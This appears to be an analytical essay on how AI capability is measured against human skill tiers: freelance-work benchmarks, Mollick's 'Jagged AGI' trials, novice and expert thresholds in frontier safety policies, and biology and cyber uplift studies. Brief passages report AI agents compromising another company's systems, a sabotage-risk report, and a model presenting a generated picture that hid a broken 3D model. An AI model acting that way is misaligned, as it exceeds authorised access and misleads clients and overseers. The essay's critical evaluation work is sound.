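*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came out in October 2025, the same month as the GDPval paper, but its results were very different. It tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects included animations, architectural plans, product designs and video games. The median project had taken the freelancers 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. Human evaluators judged whether the agent's work met the brief as well as the freelancer's had, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

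The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. Two people who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

Scores have risen quickly since then. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. (新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, based on only 218 projects because U.S. export controls had interrupted the test.) Some of the improvement may be due to a better setup, since the newer models had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two.

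In one failed task, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it used an image generator to make it, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no textures. Architects normally make such pictures from the 3D model, so someone hiring a person could reasonably take a polished picture as a sign that the 3D model was sound.

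### Why the two results differ

Both benchmarks count a model as successful if its work is at least as good as a professional's, so the pass rule alone can't explain why the result was 47.6% on one and 2.5% on the other. Neither benchmark tests conversations with clients.

The gap between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores does not seem to arise just because projects combine several tasks. A model with an independent 47.6% chance of getting each of five GDPval-like tasks right would complete all five 2.4% of the time, almost exactly the first Remote Labor Index score. But if that explained the gap, longer projects should be harder, and the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on the index did not fall as the time a human needed went up. Models still could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they finished in minutes some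 coding and digital art that would take a person hours. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

The kind of work is a better explanation. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as mostly work common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration. Their own collection has far more design, audio and video work. Models had much more trouble with these tasks, partly because the tasks require operating professional software and noticing when something looks or sounds wrong.

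Scores on professional work can vary widely with the choice of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), writing for an analyst firm, report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on their professional tasks in November 2026. They concentrated on fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity, and deliberately left out government, where the strongest models had already come close to parity on GDPval in 2025. Neither their 12% nor GDPval's 47.6% is an estimate of how much professional work models can do.

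The scoring method matters too. The research institute Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. A follow-up on six models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can earn two thirds of the marks on every task without completing any of them to that standard. OpenAI had advertised GPT-6.2 as producing professional outputs that "match industry standards" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), but the announcement did not address the standards Epoch would apply.

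### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as AI that can match the majority of human experts at most of the brainwork people do on computers. He concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he points out, most actual jobs.

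In several of Mollick's trials, Fable did what he would expect of an expert. He asked it to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, for which he knew of no public instructions. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first try. When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and planned a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had presented the plan at the end of a semester. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

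The weaknesses he found were mostly in taste and judgment. He had the model rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem in minutes once he complained, but it hadn't identified the problems itself.

Longer projects made this worse. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) reports that Mollick had teams of Fable agents build 3D worlds. They made 328 in two days, but the quality was uneven, so he told them to stop adding worlds and polish the ones they had. The agents wrote themselves a rulebook, which grew to 204 sections and about 87,500 words in 12 days, and approving a single world came to take about a day. A research paper that had seemed better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student grew to 182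 pages, because the model answered every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything.

Nearly every project had agents assigned to find faults, and they found some, but none checked whether the work as a whole had become too long or dull. Mollick thinks knowing when your own work isn't good enough is a large part of being an expert. He also admits that his instruction was vague, and that many capable human organisations burden themselves with too many rules.

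Mollick's essay describes projects he chose and judged himself, without a blind comparison, so it can't establish how often Fable matches experts. His prompts also left the model a lot of freedom. A model asked for any profitable business can pick one that suits its abilities, while Epoch's staff needed particular pieces of work done. This may partly explain why Mollick saw something close to AGI in Fable, while Epoch, in the same month, didn't find it acceptable as an employee.

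### Is the bundle filling in?

Defenders of the expert label could concede all of this and reply that models are gaining the skills they lack, and the trend supports them. On GDPval, the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5, and the best Remote Labor Index score rose more than sixfold in under a year. In April 2025, Mollick described jagged AGI as superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026, he thought the gaps were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

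A leading model's abilities also look fairly even across the subjects that benchmarks cover best. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra scores of 170 for mathematics, 164 for software engineering and 166 overall on Epoch's capability index. However, these scores don't correspond to levels of human skill, and neither subject score measures whether a client would like the model's work.

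If a model eventually does every part of a lawyer's job as well as a lawyer, it will deserve the label, however it reached that level. But establishing that will require testing the parts. Even if models improve at everything, their exam scores don't become as informative as people's. Suppose exam results and practical skill rise by the same amount from one model to the next, but practical skill is always two human standard deviations lower. A model that scores two standard deviations above the average candidate on the exam would then have only average practical skill. The human correlation of 0.7 would predict practical skill 1.4 standard deviations above average.

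Testers could measure the lag on existing models and correct for it, but it may change. The Center for AI Safety had this problem when it built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators. It adjusted the judge until the judge's overall pass rate for four older models matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

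## Novice, expert and expert-team thresholds in AI safety frameworks

AI developers also use human labels such as "novice" and "expert" to decide when a model needs stronger protections. If a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, or could replace the company's own researchers, the developer's safety policy calls for added safeguards. The level of ability that triggers these safeguards is called a capability threshold. The labels make it clear whom a developer is worried about, but it is hard to test whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each tightened the safeguards on a model before establishing that it had crossed one.

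### The tiers and what they trigger

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, has two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) lists separate thresholds instead of levels.

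| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Help a "novice" create a known threat | Secure the model, and add safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
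| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | Secure the model |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Work as a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or make AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Filter dangerous requests, vet users who need exemptions, guard against theft |
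| Anthropic, new weapons | Let a well-resourced team do without a world-leading specialist | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all its researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment, publish risk reports with outside review |

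OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Neither company means an untrained member of the public.

OpenAI doesn't define "expert". The well-resourced team in Anthropic's framework might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from top international programmes. Without a model's help, it would have to recruit specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. A new PhD from a leading university is therefore among the people who need help, although "PhD-level" is the highest level on the education scales that people use for models.

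Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had the plainest human tiers, with separate biological capability levels for enabling an amateur and enabling an expert. The 2025 versions instead described the people being helped in terms of their resources, for example as "low-resourced" actors. Ranking people by resources instead of skill would put a wealthy amateur above a specialist with no money.

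Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, added "tracked" levels in some areas alongside the existing "critical" ones. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little external accountability.

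The EU has not set a novice or expert tier. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must define their own risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For biological and similar weapons, the Code mentions both lowering the barriers for malicious people and increasing the harm they could do. OpenAI's High and Critical levels make much the same distinction.

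### Why developers chose human tiers

Tiers such as "novice" and "expert" connect a model's ability to the number of people who could use it to do harm. Far more people have a science degree than have led a weapons programme. OpenAI's stated concern at the novice threshold is that terrorist attacks would become more likely and more frequent. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it narrowed one of its security standards in 2025. It said the biological and chemical danger came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one.

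The tier also helps a developer choose safeguards. A filter that takes weeks of skilled work to get around may stop a lone student but not a team with millions of dollars. Anthropic therefore recommends that safeguards at its lower weapons threshold stop individuals and fairly small teams, and that those at the higher threshold also stop well-funded groups, including groups that try to steal the model. Helping developers choose safeguards seems to me the best reason to name a type of person, and it holds even if nobody can measure the threshold precisely.

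Lawmakers can understand "a novice could do this" without knowing how any benchmark works. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### The person helped and the system itself

A human tier in these policies can describe the person the model helps, as in OpenAI's novice threshold, or the model itself, as in Anthropic's threshold for replacing its researchers.

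A system can meet one kind of threshold without the other. A clear laboratory manual helps a beginner but can't do any work itself. A model may know as much as a specialist and still fail to guide a beginner, a problem that also arose when members of the public asked models for medical advice.

To test OpenAI's novice threshold directly, researchers would recruit volunteers with a basic technical background, give some the model and others only the tools available in 2021, and compare how far each group got on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. The difference between the groups is the uplift, which testing the model alone would not measure.

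Comparing every model with 2021 shows how small improvements add up. If each new model raises novices' chance of success by a fifth compared with the previous model, their chance after five models is about two and a half times as high. Anthropic uses a later baseline for new weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the two companies could reach different verdicts on the same results. Fixed baselines are also getting harder to recreate, because volunteers in 2026 have had years of practice with chatbots and can't forget what they learned from them.

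To apply its replacement threshold, which doesn't involve novices, Anthropic would have to find out whether its models could do everything its research scientists and engineers do, at no more than about five times the cost. Success on a sample of programming tasks would not be enough, because researchers also choose experiments, notice suspicious results and abandon projects that aren't working. Evaluators have to test these skills directly, because exam results don't show whether a model has them.

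Some thresholds both compare the model with a person and measure its effect on the people who use it. OpenAI compares a model with a mid-career engineer but defines the threshold by the model's effect on OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024. A model that could not do an engineer's job might still have that effect if it answered small questions instantly. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is described in terms of whether the model can substitute for a specialist, but the test is whether a team using the model could complete the work.

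OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has no human tier. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The threshold is criterion-referenced, meaning that it lists what the model must do, so evaluators don't have to decide which experts to compare the model with.

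### From job titles to rates of progress

Both companies also pair their research tiers with a measure of speed. OpenAI's leading indicator is the superhuman research scientist. Its lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fivefold rate would bring an increase of about 59,000 times (9⁵), so a developer could reach Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

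Doubling the rate of progress is also different from doubling what each researcher gets done. If models instantly did half of the researchers' work, people could finish at most twice as many projects, but progress might speed up by less if the projects had to share the same computers. Anthropic (2026) added this distinction in April after readers pointed out that its earlier wording could mean either.

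Anthropic changed the threshold again in July. People had asked whether it would apply if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it down, and overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic decided it would not, because the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The company conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". A rate of progress is easier to observe than whether a model "replaces a researcher", but a developer still has to estimate what the rate would have been without AI.

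Earlier revisions had already moved away from a strict sequence of levels. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, arranged models and their safeguards in numbered AI Safety Levels. In March 2025 Anthropic split its research threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress, and added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, reasoning that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels.

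Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, this time because of competition, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and doesn't commit the company to meeting the industry standard alone. The main thresholds no longer refer to an entry-level researcher. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons to better match the danger it had in mind.

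### Is a novice one level of skill?

A physics graduate and a biology graduate both have a technical education but would start a biology task with very different knowledge. OpenAI's word "relevant" narrows the group more than Anthropic's example of a degree does. The benefit from a model could still vary widely within either group.

Suppose that, under the Rasch formula, a task has a difficulty of 4 and a model adds 2 units of ability to anyone who uses it. A novice who starts at 0 goes from a 1.8% chance of success to 12%, and one who starts at 2 goes from 12% to 50%. A tester could truthfully report that the stronger novice benefited more, because their chance rose by 38 percentage points rather than 10, or that the weaker one did, because theirs rose by a factor of 6.6 rather than 4.2.

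OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful" help and Anthropic's is "significant" help, but neither company gives a number. A trial's result therefore depends on whom the testers recruit and how they express the gain, and people can still disagree about how much help is too much.

### Is expertise the main obstacle?

Anthropic says a shortage of human expertise is currently "the primary barrier" to developing new biological and chemical weapons with catastrophic potential. The claim is more plausible for the team in that threshold than for a lone novice, because the team already has money and trained staff. Besides expertise, a novice may lack materials, equipment, practical skill and people to work with.

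OpenAI gives a large role to obstacles other than a lack of expertise when it discusses nuclear weapons. It points to classified knowledge and the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for further research, partly because no one can study them fully outside classified settings.

The value of added knowledge depends on what else a group lacks. Suppose a project needs knowledge, materials, practical skill and organisation, and a group has independent chances of 10%, 20%, 20% and 50% of having each. Its chance of having all four is 0.2%. A model that supplied all the knowledge would raise that to 2%, a tenfold increase that still leaves failure very likely. If the group had started with an 80% chance of having the knowledge, the same model would raise its overall chance only from 1.6% to 2%.

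In real life these chances are not independent. People usually acquire specialist knowledge in a laboratory, where they also gain practical skill, contacts and access to equipment. Few people have had the knowledge without the rest, so past cases don't easily show which part was the obstacle. A model could give many people the knowledge alone. They might succeed less often than that knowledge suggests, or the model might help with the other obstacles too. OpenAI's biological tests already cover laboratory troubleshooting and getting supplies as well as factual knowledge.

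The thresholds are broader than the word "expertise" suggests. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers obtaining and using a weapon, not just understanding one. Testers can't run an experiment that measures that whole outcome, so they measure parts of the process. When they infer the outcome from those parts, they have to assume that knowledge is the main obstacle.

### Does risk rise with the tier?

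OpenAI sets its High threshold at helping a novice make a known threat and its Critical threshold at helping an expert make a new one. The thresholds differ in both the person's skill and the type of threat, so the greater danger at Critical may come entirely from the threat. If so, ranking people by skill adds nothing to the order of the thresholds.

The expected harm that a model adds is roughly the number of attempts, times the increase in the chance of success, times the harm from each success. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that novices make ten attempts a year, a model raises their chance of success by two percentage points, and each success kills 1,000 people. The model then adds 200 expected deaths a year. If expert groups make one attempt a century, the model raises their chance of success by 20 points, and each success kills a million people, it adds 2,000 expected deaths a year.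 If each expert success kills 50,000 people instead, the model adds only 100, and the novice tier is more dangerous.

OpenAI ranks the expert tier as worse because it thinks a new threat of the severity it describes could kill millions. A policy that ranked that tier as worse for every kind of harm would be harder to defend.

Models may not reach the tiers in order. An expert can ask a precise question, recognise a wrong answer and pick out the one good idea in ten, whereas a novice may follow the first plausible mistake. A very capable but unreliable model could therefore help experts before it helps novices, so if tests show no benefit to novices, a developer can't infer that the model is still far from the expert threshold. Anthropic's separate thresholds fit this possibility better than a single ordered scale would.

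### Acting without proof

Developers have to decide what to do when tests leave doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so uncertainty favoured stronger protection. That month Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, although it had not determined that the model had reached the threshold for biological and similar weapons.

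The research thresholds caused the same difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI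 had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, but in response to a separate incident rather than the threshold. Its agents had compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face.

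On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In sessions led by experts, Astra then found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks. This is much closer to the threshold than an exam score would be, because the model did the kind of work that the definition describes. OpenAI still had to use judgment to infer from these examples that Astra could do the same to "many" protected systems.

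OpenAI also had to decide what safeguards the threshold required while deciding whether Astra had crossed it. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. The framework called for development to halt until it had done so. In practice, OpenAI paused some work, continued some under stricter controls and wrote the new safeguards in the meantime. It released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), with tighter limits on the model's most advanced cyber abilities. In August it had promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

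Anthropic went further in November, when it declared a threshold met on the basis of a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's definition covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But no test of Mythos 5.2 could show whether the forecast was right.

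## Trials with novices and experts: how the tiers are measured

In 2025 the leading language model outscored 94% of the virologists who took a test of practical laboratory questions. That summer, novices who could use models of the same generation were no more likely than other novices to finish a set of laboratory tasks. Many of the developers' safety thresholds depend on whether a model can help a novice do an expert's work, and the two results suggest different answers. In a third method, used mostly in cybersecurity, testers give the model tasks graded by how many years of experience a person would need to do them.

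### Questions written for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues released in 2025, asks about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. Experts got 21.1% of the text-only questions right.

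*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar expert score of 22.2%. It also reports the 94% figure and adds that the model beat the virologists even within their own specialities.

A score of 22% sounds terrible for a specialist, but much of it is due to the marking. Each question comes with several statements, between four and ten on tests of this kind, and an answer counts only if the test-taker picks out every true statement and no false ones. Suppose that every question has seven statements and that a person has the same independent chance of judging each one correctly. The scores that Zhang and colleagues report would then correspond to these chances:

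| Group | Whole questions right | Single statements right |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 65% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | 81% |
| Novices with the internet and language models | 27.7% | 83% |

The experts score more than four times as high as the unaided novices on whole questions, but only about 1.2 times as high on single statements. Both figures are correct, but a headline such as "five times as accurate" depends heavily on the marking rule. On single statements, the gap between the experts and the novices with models nearly disappears.

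The experts also worked under harder conditions than virologists normally do. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

A low expert score can also mean that experts disagree, or that the answer key is wrong, as it was for many questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A model that scores higher than the experts knows more than they do if the questions are simply hard, but if experts disagree, it may only share the opinions of the people who wrote the key.

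The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has the same difficulty with its own science questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives expert scores of 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and says the best models exceed the expert baseline by up to 60%. That increase is relative to the expert score, so in biology it takes 38% to about 61%, and the best model still missed roughly four questions in ten. The "PhD-level" baseline also included some people whom AISI considered equivalent to PhD holders, such as those who had worked in biosecurity policy for at least four years. Someone with that background may know a lot about biological risk but little about laboratory problems, such as why a cell culture has died.

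A high VCT score is evidence that a model answers a certain kind of question better than most virologists can in half an hour. The Beam report likewise describes its result as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. No novice takes part in the test, so it can't show what a novice would do with the answers.

### Tasks graded by years of experience

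In cybersecurity a model can do the work itself. AISI gives models tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, and sorts the tasks into four tiers. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of them:

| Tier | What a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little knowledge of cybersecurity, like a data analyst | 18 |
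| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI assigns a task to a tier by judging how much skill and experience a person would need to complete it. A test publisher building an age scale would instead give the task to people with two, five and twelve years' experience and record who succeeds. AISI's wording has also changed over time. In December 2025 it described apprentice level as less than one year of experience.

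AISI's estimates of how long each task takes are based on more measurement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that human experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, and that experts estimated the times for the rest. Only a few of the measured times are for the six longest tasks.

In late 2023, models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and two years later the best ones solved about half. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

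Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports later expert-tier results: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI usually gives a model five attempts at each task, and the smallest number of tasks that fits all four percentages is 21. If there were 21 tasks, GPT-5.5 had three more successful attempts than Mythos Preview out of 105, and Mythos Preview's drop from 73% would be about five attempts. The results separate the top two models from the other two, but the gap between the top two is too small to rank them.

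Models managed apprentice tasks well before expert ones, so tasks that are harder for people are, on average, harder for models too. Models of similar strength also seem to have similar profiles across the tiers. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four tiers.

Within the tiers, the order of difficulty for humans is a much less reliable guide to which tasks models can do. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. GPT-5.5, for example, solved all six tasks that should take an expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt once AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process. Yet it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-tier tasks. If both results come from the same collection of tasks, all of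 those failures were on tasks that would take an expert less than eight hours.

The label also depends on the token limit. AISI caps some tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old and new models, and allows 50 million in others. The same model could therefore look like a practitioner in one report and an expert in another.

Even an expert-tier task tests only one skill, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over. The Last Ones was the first range that any model completed. It is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

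On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't plant a way in. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

This result is criterion-referenced, so it needs no estimate of how many years of experience Zero Energy represents. It is better evidence about the system itself than any tier label. It is weaker evidence of how far a beginner would get with the public version of the model, where safeguards might block the request.

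### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A model can't do the physical work of biology, so testers need people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that the researchers describe as the largest and longest of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks that stand in for the stages of producing a virus.

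Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields and about a third from other sciences or engineering, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They were therefore fairly close to the "basic technical background" in the developers' thresholds.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the people with models succeeding and 55.3% of those without. Among those who attended nearly every session, that gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant.

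The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that models had no effect, because so few people finished. With five finishers in the internet group, the other group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result. The data are compatible with models cutting the chance of finishing by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, which was too optimistic about both the novices and the models.

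After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that people with AI models had about 1.4 times the success rate of people without them on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also split the four later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of these, a larger share of the people with AI models succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the same few capable people can put their group ahead at every step. I still think a modest benefit is more likely than none.

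The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately, so even a large effect would not have shown that a novice could set up and run a whole project alone.

### Novices with written problems

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with problems that people solve on a computer. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of difficult biology questions and exercises, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with models.

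Their summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance is odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is a chance of about 18%. The novices with models were therefore right about three and a half times as often as those without.

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts and 10.4% for novices without models. The exception was a molecular biology test, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

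This result is weaker than the sample of 57 suggests. Forty-seven participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and worked only on the long exercises, usually one each. The other ten, who had studied subjects such as English and philosophy, took the written tests, including all four with expert scores. They alternated between working with and without models in a fixed rather than random order. Each answered many questions, so their average gain is probably real, but ten people can't represent novices in general. The experts worked without models, so the comparison shows how much models help novices, but it doesn't show that novices would match experts if both used models.

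Models didn't help novices on a long virology exercise, where those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper. The instructions were also missing a section by mistake. If the researchers' explanation is right, part of the models' benefit on other tasks came from helping novices find the right source quickly.

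### Why the trials disagree

Both studies used models from about the same period, so the models' knowledge can't explain much of the difference. Refusals can't explain much of it either, because the laboratory participants used models without the usual safety filters, and about 90% of the people with models in the computer study gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards.

An obvious explanation is that a model's answer completes a written task, but in the laboratory someone still has to carry it out. AISI's own results fit this. In one study, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment, close to Zhang and colleagues' figure. For growing cells in the laboratory trial, the equivalent ratio is only 1.8. Participants in both groups of that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are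 easier to copy from a video than from a description.

But a lack of manual skill only partly explains the results. Growing cells is supposed to depend on a practised eye and touch, yet novices did unexpectedly well at it, and it was the task where models seemed to help most. One of the tasks where models failed to help depended heavily on information. Participants had to work out which materials they needed, and the models often gave them wrong answers. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right materials. A model can therefore do well on expert questions and still be wrong about the particular facts a job requires.

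Longer tasks can make a model's relative benefit larger but harder to detect. Suppose a job has three stages and a model raises the chance of passing each from 50% to 60%. The chance of finishing rises from 12.5% to 21.6%, a bigger relative gain than at any one stage. In a trial with 77 people in each group, about ten would finish without the model and 17 with it, a difference that would not usually be statistically significant.

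Much also depends on how well people use the model. On the molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice what novices scored with help from models. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Copying the answer may be a beginner's best strategy on a written test, but it won't work in a laboratory, where the beginner has to notice what has gone wrong and describe it before the model can help. The medical trial in which members of the public consulted a model had shown a similar gap between how well the model did alone and how well people did with its help.

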